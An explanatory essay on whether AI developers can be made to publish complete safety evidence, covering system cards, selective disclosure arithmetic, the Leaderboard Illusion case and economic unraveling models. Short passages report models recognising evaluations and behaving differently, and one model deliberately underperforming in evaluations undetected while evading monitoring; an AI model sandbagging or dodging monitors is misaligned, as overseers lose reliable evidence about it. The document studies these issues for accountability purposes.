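# Honest or Selected: Whether an AI Model's Owner Can Be Made to Publish Safety Proofs That Tell the Whole Story

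## What a safety proof is and how a true one can mislead

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release and publish some of the results. Testers question the model or give it tasks to find out, for example, whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent, can break into a computer network, or covers up its own mistakes. Customers, insurers and governments rely on the results because few of them could run such tests themselves. The company that owns the model usually chooses the tests, runs them, and decides which results to share.

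Suppose a model's owner, Larkfield, runs ten safety tests on a new model. The model passes three: it refuses direct requests for weapon instructions, it does not reveal personal data, and it resists one well-known trick for getting around its safeguards. It fails the other seven, including one in which a tester splits the same weapon request into small pieces over a long conversation. Larkfield publishes the three passes, with correct scores and a fair account of the method, and does not mention the seven failures. Everything it publishes is true, but a reader who takes the three tests for the whole record will think the model passes most safety tests, when it failed seven of the ten it was given.

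Larkfield's three results are a safety proof, meaning any evidence that someone publishes to show that a model is safe enough. Safety proofs come in four common forms. Only one of them is a mathematical proof, and it proves something much narrower than safety.

### Four forms of safety proof

The proof is usually a set of the owner's own test results, which it publishes alongside a new model in a document called a system card (or model card, or model report). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs past 200 pages, and the company ran most of the tests in it in-house. A long card may still be hard to check. Reports can give few details of how an owner reached its results, and no common standard governs what they include, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *What do model reports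 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several cards on their chemistry and biology tests and found that all of them gave few examples of the test material and little detail about the testing conditions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that earlier card, and that the same is true across much of the industry.

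A safety case is more ambitious. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a report that sets out an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks this into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. For example, an owner might claim that its model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, offer the model's poor scores on a set of hacking exercises as evidence, and argue that a real attack is harder than any of the exercises. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and engineers there have long used the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins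 and her colleagues object that AI safety cases rely mostly on tests done at deployment, so that a system counts as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. In other industries, the case also rests on design decisions made over years. If they are right, an AI safety case depends unusually heavily on the test record being complete.

When an outside auditor writes the report, someone other than the owner does at least part of the measuring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Much outside work is lighter than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside laboratories running their own tests, reviewers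 commenting on OpenAI's methods, and subject experts trying the model on problems from their own field. A reader told only that "external experts assessed the model" cannot tell which of these took place, so *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that auditors publish the context of each audit. The owner may also keep a say in what the auditor examines and, under many current contracts, in what the auditor publishes.

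The cryptographic proof replaces trust in a person with a calculation that anyone can check. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the owner publishes a test score, a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that fix the model's behaviour), and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that weights with that fingerprint produced the test's outputs from its inputs, without revealing the weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to training data, so that an owner can answer an auditor's question about a secret dataset and prove that it computed the answer honestly. Larkfield could attach such a proof to each of its three passes, and the proofs would not reveal that seven other tests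 took place.

### Fabricated, selected and uninformative results

A safety proof can be fabricated. Larkfield might publish a pass for a test that its model failed or never took. An owner can invent outputs when its model's weights are secret, and South and colleagues set out to solve this problem. Fabrication is at least a definite falsehood. An examiner with access to the model can catch it by running the test again, and a court might hold the owner to account for the lie.

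None of that catches a selected result. If someone reruns Larkfield's three tests, the model will pass them again. The reader makes the error by inferring from three tests that the model as a whole is safe, which Larkfield never claimed. This is selective disclosure, which means publishing true results that favour the owner and withholding the others. The question of whether an owner can be forced or induced to tell the whole story is about selective disclosure, and a remedy for fabrication may not prevent it.

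Selective publication weakens claims of safety more than claims of ability. One published case of a model proving a hard theorem shows that it can prove hard theorems, even if the company hides many failed attempts. But a safety claim is that something does not happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a score of 99.9% is then less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because the claim has to rule those cases out. A selective owner withholds those failures. How much this weakens the published evidence can be calculated from the number of tests the owner ran and the chance that an unsafe model passes each one.

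An owner can also select results without hiding a whole test. It can test several snapshots of a model during training, or try several versions of one test, and report only the best result. Anthropic's card contains an example of how results can differ between versions. The company had updated a test of practical virology knowledge, on which a higher score means a more worrying model. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic printed both pairs of figures and does not consider the differences meaningful, but an owner that wanted one model to look less worrying than the other could have printed only the pair that favored it.

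An honest result can also mislead if the test measures little. Larkfield could publish all ten results and still tell the public almost nothing if the tests don't resemble any situation in which the model will be used. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test.

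One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledged that models may do this more consistently than researchers believe. In trials where researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

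Some evidence runs against the usual fear that models behave better under observation. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests with how they behaved in comparable moments of real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. On a test of whether the model respects warnings, the gaps ran from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling the model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but what the model thought the test was for did. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they inferred the right purpose, and in 22.8% when they thought they were being tested for resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six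 models is a small sample. Still, a complete and honest record of that test would have made these models look worse than they were in use, and some other test might make them look better than they were by as much.

This limits every remedy for selection. Together, a public register of tests, an examiner whom the owner did not pick, a cryptographic proof and a disclosure statute can at best reveal all ten of Larkfield's results, but none of them ensures that the tests are any good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting evaluations, warns that developers may present a high score for complete reporting as if it showed rigorous testing. Navaie goes further, arguing that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, since the range of possible inputs is effectively unbounded. Full disclosure probably still helps a little, because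 outsiders can only criticise a test that they know about.

### Why owners hold results back

Larkfield has commercial reasons for its silence. A clean card helps it sell to a hospital or a ministry that is comparing suppliers. If a test fails a week before launch, the company has to delay the launch or explain the failure in the card. And if the model later does harm, a published failure could help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the people who judge whether a model is too risky to release work for a company that is also competing on speed and market position. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues add that less cautious companies can make similar safety claims at lower cost. An owner that would prefer to be candid therefore has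 to compete with less candid rivals.

None of this shows that owners bury their failures in practice, and some publish unwelcome results. Anthropic's card records that Mythos 5.1 is a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI volunteered the finding about Astra's undetected underperformance. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites the news site Axios as reporting that most results of the internal tests in which models got past monitors and guardrails are not public. A large private record is compatible with both honest reporting and selection, and an outsider who sees only the published part has no good way to tell which it is.

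Owners also have legitimate reasons to withhold information, the plainest being security. A test of whether a model will help build a weapon contains requests that work on some models, and publishing them would give them to attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) adds that the more of a test is public, the harder it is to establish that the next model did not train on it, which spoils the test for everyone. Owners may also want to protect trade secrets, because test reports can reveal how they built or trained a model. This reason is awkward because what companies consider commercially secret often overlaps with information about risk, as RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* notes, relaying a Reuters report. Privacy matters more as tests become more realistic. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison used anonymised records of people using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and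 an owner cannot simply publish the conversations behind such a study.

Most of these reasons justify withholding a test's contents, but they rarely justify withholding its verdict or the fact that it happened. Without publishing any prompts, Larkfield could state that it ran ten tests and that its model failed seven. News that a particular safeguard fails may help attackers target it, however, and a short delay for repairs seems reasonable in that case. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends publishing aggregate results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the detailed evidence.

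Preliminary and broken tests are harder to deal with. Developers run many rough trials, some with faulty scoring, and a card that listed them all without comment would confuse readers more than inform them. Anthropic plans to drop one test, of whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening of companies that make DNA to order, because it doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work. It reported the result this time anyway. But an owner has much more reason to look for faults in the tests its model failed than in the tests it passed. Larkfield could sincerely find something wrong with all seven of the tests its model failed. An outsider can judge the excuse only if the owner discloses the result along with the reason for discounting it, or if it set the rules for discarding a test before it saw the score.

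### Compulsion, incentive and who decides

Compulsion or incentives might bring the seven failures into the open. Under compulsion, a legislature, a regulator or a court requires disclosure and punishes an owner that falls short. Incentives make full disclosure benefit the owner: customers treat silence as a bad sign, an insurer charges less to an owner with a complete record, or the owner forfeits a deposit if a hidden failure is discovered. The two overlap, since a company may treat a small fine as the price of withholding information. In practice, compulsion needs someone who can find out what the owner left out, while incentives can sometimes rely on what the public observes, including the owner's silence.

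Either lever can operate within several disclosure arrangements, which differ in who controls the tests and the results. Under voluntary disclosure, the owner decides both what to test and what to publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026 and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested many of the others privately. American developers publish more, though not always promptly. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Both companies had promised the White House that they would report on significant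 new models.

Mandatory disclosure removes the owner's choice of whether to report, and the wording of the duty determines what other choices it removes. Larkfield could meet a duty to summarise its safety testing by describing only its three passes, but a duty to report every test begun would require it to account for all ten. The owner may still design the tests and run its first experiments in a form that the law does not count as a test.

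Under third-party commissioning, someone other than the owner chooses, instructs and pays the examiner. Ordinary outside testing does not meet this definition. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and states that no payment depends on the results, which removes the most obvious incentive to report favourable results, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite back. If a regulator or a pool of insurers had commissioned the ten tests, Larkfield could not have hidden the seven failures, because it would never have controlled the results. It could still have practised on similar tests in private until its model passed, and the examiner would still have needed Larkfield's cooperation to access the model.

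## How much selection weakens the evidence

A pass is evidence of safety because an unsafe model would probably have failed. That reasoning no longer holds if the owner tried many times and published only the best result. A short calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence.

No test is perfect, so an unsafe model will sometimes pass. Let q be the false pass rate, the chance that an unsafe model passes a given test once. The model then fails that test with probability 1 − q. If the owner runs k tests, and the result of one has no bearing on the result of another, the model fails all of them with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that it passes at least one is therefore

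1 − (1 − q)^k

If a strict test has a false pass rate of 5%, an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing on one try. The chance of at least one pass rises to 40% with ten tries, 64% with 20, and 75% with 27. So an owner with 27 tries can usually publish a pass for an unsafe model, even though the test catches 95% of unsafe models on each try.

### What one published pass is worth

A customer who sees the pass wants to know how likely the model is to be safe. That depends on how often safe models produce such a pass and how often unsafe ones do. Suppose half of all models are safe, a safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes it 20% of the time. If every owner must run the test once and publish the result, then out of 200 models, 95 of the 100 safe ones and 20 of the 100 unsafe ones pass. So 95 of the 115 passing models are safe, or about 83%.

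Now suppose each owner runs ten such tests in private and publishes one pass if it gets any. Practically all of the 100 safe models pass at least once, and so do about 89 of the unsafe ones. Of those 189 models, 100 are safe, or about 53%. The reader started at 50%, so the published pass barely changes their estimate.

| Private tests run | Unsafe models with at least one pass | Chance of safety after one published pass |
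|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 27 | 99.8% | 50% |

The same arithmetic applies to Larkfield, the imaginary company that published three passes and withheld seven failures. A reader who believes Larkfield ran only three tests would put the chance that its model is safe at 99%. That estimate would fall to 76% if the reader knew these were the best three of ten, and to roughly four in ten million if the reader saw all ten results, because a safe model almost never fails seven of these tests. The last figure is far too extreme for real life, because real tests cover different dangers and their results tend to be correlated. But the order of the three estimates would stay the same under more realistic assumptions.

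Knowing k lets a reader correct for selection by using the right row of the table instead of the top one. This removes false confidence but doesn't reveal the seven failures. Knowing k also protects honest owners. If a reader doesn't know k and thinks it equally likely that the owner ran one test or ten, a published pass raises their confidence only to 64%, so an owner that ran one test loses much of the credit it earned.

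### When tests resemble one another

The formula treats every try as independent, which overstates the problem. A model that refuses one direct request for weapon instructions will probably refuse a reworded version too. If ten tests always gave the same result, running all ten would give the owner no more chances to get a favorable result than running one.

Real cases lie between these extremes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied companies that test many variants of a model in private and submit the best one to a public ranking. They calculated how large a lead the winner needs before it counts as evidence of a real advantage. In their scenarios, 27 related variants increased the required lead as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how closely the variants' scores moved together. As a rough guide, putting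 5 and 19 into the formula with a 5% false pass rate gives a 23% to 62% chance of a false pass, which is lower than the 75% for 27 independent tries but still far above the 5% for a single try.

The correlation between variants is also easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen trained several variants of one small model and found a correlation of 0.90 between them when they pooled the answers to all the questions. For the combined score that a ranking would use, the correlation was only 0.46. That score gave equal weight to a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions and a mathematics test of 1,319, and the smaller test, being noisier, accounted for 91% of the chance variation. The combined score's correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in the knowledge test, rather than single questions, as the unit of chance, so even researchers with all the data can get very different answers.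 An owner might therefore say truthfully that its variants agree on most questions and still gain a good deal by picking the best.

Outsiders usually know neither the number of hidden variants nor how alike they are. Yang and Chen instead ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. For the top model on one version of a public leaderboard, the answer was eight, assuming a correlation of at least 0.56 between any two variants. They suggest that the operator of a ranking ask each company for the number of candidates and for a record showing that it fixed the list before it saw any scores, which the number alone would not prove. The other remedy is to test the winner again on new material, so that the scores used to choose the model are not also used to measure it.

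### Where an owner can select

An owner makes choices throughout the process, and any choice made after seeing a score can serve as another try. It can therefore get ten chances without running ten separate tests.

- Which model version to test. Besides picking the best of several snapshots, an owner can report on one version and sell another. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven publish safety figures, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model customers reach is the one in the safety report.
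- Which test to use, when several cover the same danger.
- Which prompts and tools to allow. A model without a search engine or a way to run code will look less useful to an attacker. An owner that wants a low score for dangerous ability can report the barest set-up.
- Which random seed to keep. Models pick their words partly at random, and the seed is the number that fixes those random picks. A second run with a new seed can turn a narrow failure into a narrow pass.
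- When to stop. An owner can go on testing until the failure rate dips below its limit, or call off a search for weaknesses while the record is still clean.
- Where to set the pass mark. *MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting format for high-stakes uses of AI, includes a candid example. The system it documents averaged 0.92, but with a minimum of 0.80 on every dimension it would have failed on two of them. The developers had set no minimum in advance, and they report this as a finding. Another owner might have printed only the average, or settled on a minimum that its system happened to clear.
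- Which results to print. Drug companies made the same choice when they published their favourable trials and left the others in a drawer.

An owner that hires outside examiners may also be able to choose among their verdicts.

These choices multiply, so the number of chances to pass grows quickly. Three snapshots, four sets of prompts and three seeds make 36 combinations. If the results were independent, an unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each test would pass at least one 84% of the time. In practice the results would be heavily correlated, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the system card could accurately describe the combination that passed and mention only that one test.

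### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of this kind in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a site that ranks models by how much people like their answers. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry method, a standard way to rate players from their match results. A high rank attracts press coverage and customers.

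In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could enter several versions of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, see how each one scored, and make only the best public. To identify the companies doing this, they collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Including a separate ranking for tasks with images, Meta's total was 43. Some of these attributions may be wrong, since models do not always identify their maker correctly. The conference version adds that the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

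Most of the team worked at Cohere, which had models on the same ranking, and they disclose this.

Simulations give an estimate of how much a company gains from private testing. In one, variants with an average score of 1200 competed in simulated contests. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than without private testing. In another, a company with weaker models overtook a stronger rival because the rival entered only one model and could not pick the best of several.

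They then tried it on the real site in March 2025, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between. The margins of error are around 20 points or more in each direction, so the scores of the identical copies are statistically indistinguishable, but a company that may keep the higher score still gains four places by luck.

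Private testing also gives a company more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues trained one model with no Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site, the first model won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model and the second won 49.9%. On a general-knowledge test, the first scored 66.5% and the second 65.9%. A company can apparently train a model to do better on a particular test without improving it more broadly, and hidden practice on safety tests could have the same effect.

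Arena disputed much of this. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It rejected the paper's original simulation, which had put the gain at 100 points or more, because the result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen. The 50-point figure comes from the revised paper, where one summary line still gives about 100 points from ten variants. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors voted. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and cannot show what happens on the live site.

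*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that appears to come from Arena, distinguishes differences in quality between variants from luck in the votes. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one gives the public a better model, and rankings are partly meant to help companies do that. Only luck in the votes makes the winning score misleading. This distinction probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates, because Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality, while Arena simulated identical ones.

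The distinction applies to safety as well. An owner that tests 20 snapshots and releases the safest one helps its customers. That snapshot's score will still be somewhat too good, and someone has to test the snapshot again to find out by how much. Arena can use new votes for this. An owner usually reports a result once in a system card, and no stream of new tests follows to correct it.

The Llama 4 release also involved a choice of model version. Arena had listed an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and it later added the version the public could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Arena was updating its own policies.

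Some of the rules have changed since. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), labels the score of any model tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the model on the site is the one it will release. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had complained that Arena listed 47 models as retired when 205 had quietly disappeared from nearly all contests.

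Companies may still test many variants, see the results privately, and withdraw a variant before its score settles. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. The policy includes neither. New votes should now remove most of the luck from a published score, but the number of private tries can remain secret.

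The findings of Singh and colleagues are evidence that companies will try many variants and publish one when the rules allow it and the result matters commercially. The study did not cover safety tests, and nothing in its data suggests that Meta or Google hid a failed one.

### What safety reports leave out

Evidence on safety reporting is less direct, because researchers can examine only what companies publish. The broadest survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Twelve companies published tests of what their main model could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their main model's risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

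Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to the same motives that Larkfield had, winning sales and avoiding lawsuits. The average score for all kinds of disclosure was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but this probably exaggerates the decline because the team had replaced more than half of the criteria and made some of the others stricter. The survey covers models current in May 2025, and individual companies may have changed their practice since then.

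A company's promises about testing matter too, because a vague promise leaves it free to choose later. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard.

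All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining how to measure them, which lets an owner decide after the test whether its model has passed. But the scores are based on written commitments, and a company may test more carefully than its framework requires.

Owners also revise their frameworks without always saying what they changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions and compared each change with the company's account of the revision. The accounts did not identify 64% of the significant changes clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a general mention of the subject counts. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to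 identify these than changes that strengthened one. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Most of the old and new texts are public, so a patient reader could find the changes by comparing them.

Documentation is often thin for models whose weights anyone can download. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% of the 500 had some safety-specific content. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it or what failures they had seen. More popular models were no better documented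 than less popular ones.

Missing results do not prove concealment. Apart from the legitimate reasons for withholding a result, a company may never have run the test, or may lack the staff to write up everything it does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety testing, similarly notes that developers' reports may omit attacks nobody ran as well as results that are hard to disclose, and that fuller documentation may simply reflect a greater capacity to produce it. The nine companies that did not meet the Transparency Index's criterion for risk evaluation may have tested in private or not at all, and the public record looks the same in both cases.

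Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because each one had to be shown to the public to collect votes. Owners can run safety tests entirely on their own computers, where outsiders have no comparable way to count them. Readers of a system card therefore have to guess k if they want to correct for selection.

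## Whether public suspicion is enough to force disclosure

A reader who cannot count an owner's tests can still be suspicious about tests that seem to be missing. If customers treated every gap in a system card as a failure, Larkfield would gain nothing by leaving out its seven failures and might as well publish them. Economists have an argument, called unraveling, that such suspicion leads to disclosure without any law. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, each give a version of it.

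Suppose an outside laboratory grades every AI model from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest), and each grade is equally common. An owner can publish its model's grade or withhold it, but cannot publish a false one. Customers pay more for a model they expect to have a higher grade.

If every owner keeps quiet, customers expect the average grade, which is 3. Owners with a 4 or a 5 look better if they publish, so they do. The silent owners now have grades 1 to 3, and customers who realise this expect a 2. Owners with a 3 therefore publish as well. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so owners with a 2 publish too. Only grade 1 remains, and its owners gain nothing from silence because everyone can work out their grade.

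The argument assumes that customers know the owner has a grade, that publishing it is free, that customers can check what the owner publishes, and that they think the worst of an owner that stays silent. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI safety tests.

### Owners that may have nothing to publish

An owner might be silent because it never ran the test. Ronald Dye worked out the consequences of this possibility in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Jung and Kwon developed the idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Both papers are about company managers and investors, but the reasoning also applies to model owners and their customers.

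Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The owner has evidence of the quality with probability p, and an owner without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Customers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. An owner with evidence will publish it only if the quality is higher than t, the price customers pay for a model whose owner publishes nothing. Since customers are right on average, t equals the average quality of all such models.

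Two groups of owners are silent. Those with no evidence make up 1 − p of the total, and their models have an average quality of 1/2. Those hiding a result below t make up pt of the total, and their models have an average quality of t/2. So

t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

This rearranges to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

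| Chance that the owner has evidence (p) | Results below this are hidden (t) | Share of owners that are silent | Share of silent owners that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Unraveling begins here too, but it stops partway because an owner with a poor result can pass for one that never tested. More testing substantially reduces the share of owners hiding a result only when nearly everyone is known to have tested. When p, the probability that an owner has tested, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each owner hides a narrower range of results, but more owners have a result to hide, so the share of all owners hiding something goes from 21% to 22%.

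Suspicion also hurts owners that have nothing to hide, such as a small developer that could not afford the test. At p = 0.9, an owner that never tested has a model of average quality, 0.5, but receives a price of 0.24 because other owners conceal bad results.

Some of the nine companies that fell short on risk evaluation in the Transparency Index may never have tested, so customers have no good reason to assume the worst about any one of them.

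Bad news from elsewhere can lead an owner to publish a result it had withheld. Suppose p is 0.5 and an owner is withholding a result of 0.35, which is below the cut-off of 0.41. An outside researcher then shows that the model's quality cannot be above 0.6. Customers lower their estimate for a model with no published result to 0.25, so the owner now gains by publishing its 0.35. Jung and Kwon point out that an owner who responds to bad news with a result less bad than people feared probably had that result all along.

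### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia dropped a different assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). In his model, everyone knows that the owner has the result, but publishing it harms the owner, for example because competitors can use it.

Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that publishing costs c. If owners hide every result below t, customers expect a model without published results to have a quality of t/2. An owner at the cut-off must do equally well by publishing, which leaves it with t − c, or staying silent, which gives it t/2. So t = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, owners hide the bottom fifth of results. An owner with a result of 0.15 could raise its price by 0.05 by publishing, but would pay 0.1 to do so. At a cost of 0.5, nobody publishes.

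Publishing a safety test might harm the model's owner by revealing a trade secret or a weakness that attackers could exploit, or by prompting a lawsuit. The risk of a lawsuit is worse for readers than a harm that is the same for every result, because it mainly discourages owners from publishing failures, which are the results customers most need to see.

Customers in Verrecchia's model judge AI models correctly on average when the owners stay silent. They know that these models are in the bottom fifth and pay accordingly, but they can't tell a model just below the cut-off from a disastrous one. That difference may matter a great deal if they are choosing a model for a hospital.

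### An unknown number of tests

Larkfield's customers also don't know how many tests it ran. Lou's *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes the general problem, in which a sender can prove each piece of evidence it discloses but can't prove that it has disclosed everything.

If customers knew that Larkfield had run ten tests, they could apply the unraveling argument to each of the seven unpublished results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that even a known upper limit would be enough. If everyone knows that an owner can run at most ten extra tests, it can run ten meaningless ones and publish them all, which proves that it had no capacity left for a hidden one. This would not help an AI company much, because it can run an automated test thousands of times and no customer knows its limit.

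When customers don't know the limit, their trust in a result depends on whether the owner could gain from testing further. Dai and colleagues give an example in which the receiver has three possible responses, which for an AI model might be to reject it, use it with restrictions, or use it freely. An owner whose first result wins unrestricted use has no reason to look for more evidence. But if the first result wins only restricted use, the owner has a reason to run another test in private, since it can publish the outcome if it is good and fall back on the first result if it is not. Customers know this, and an honest owner that stopped at a middling result can't prove that it stopped, so they discount its result too.

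A published pass can still be informative if the test is strict enough. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) consider a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer who will buy only if the chance that it is good is at least 75%. A good product always passes the test. The seller runs the test a random number of times, which the customer can't observe, and publishes one pass if it gets any. If the seller runs the test n times on average, a published pass is just enough to persuade the customer when a bad product has a 1/(2n + 1) chance of passing each run. That chance is 33% for one run, 4.8% for an average of ten, and 1.8% for an average of 27. The seller chooses the stricter test voluntarily because the customer wouldn't buy after a pass on an easier one.

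This is probably the best theoretical case for suspicion, since the customer reaches the right estimate without seeing any failures. But a third of bad products still get a published pass, and the customer has to know both the false pass rate and roughly how many times sellers run the test. Arieli and Stewart also assume that each result is independent of the others. Customers rarely know any of this about AI safety tests.

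### How the cost of a test matters

Customers can better guess how many tests were run if each one is expensive. In Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009), customers can't see how much research the seller does. The seller does more than it would if they could watch, and it usually publishes everything it finds. If customers see less research than they expect, they can assume the missing results were bad, so the seller has to produce the full amount to prove its honesty. Henry also finds cases where the seller still withholds results, and others where a duty to disclose does harm by discouraging useful research.

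*Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) finds that a seller that can keep testing and hide its failures can still persuade a customer by showing enough favourable results, provided that each test is accurate enough. For example, suppose a customer demands ten passes on a test that a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. On average, the owner of a safe model needs about 10.5 runs to collect them, while the owner of an unsafe model needs 200. If each run costs $10,000, that is about $105,000 for the safe model and $2 million for the unsafe one. If the contract is worth $1 million, an owner that knows its model is unsafe has no financial reason to try.

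If each run costs $100, the same owner can expect to collect its ten passes for $20,000, which is well worth paying. To deter it, the customer would have to demand more than 500 passes, or more than 500,000 if the contract were worth $1 billion. Customers can't read an unlimited number of results, and Felgenhauer and Schulte find that a seller who can present only a limited number, and who has too much at stake, cannot persuade anyone.

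Suspicion should therefore work better for a laboratory trial with human volunteers, which may take months, than for a set of questions that a computer can run and score overnight. Many tests in a system card are closer to the set of questions.

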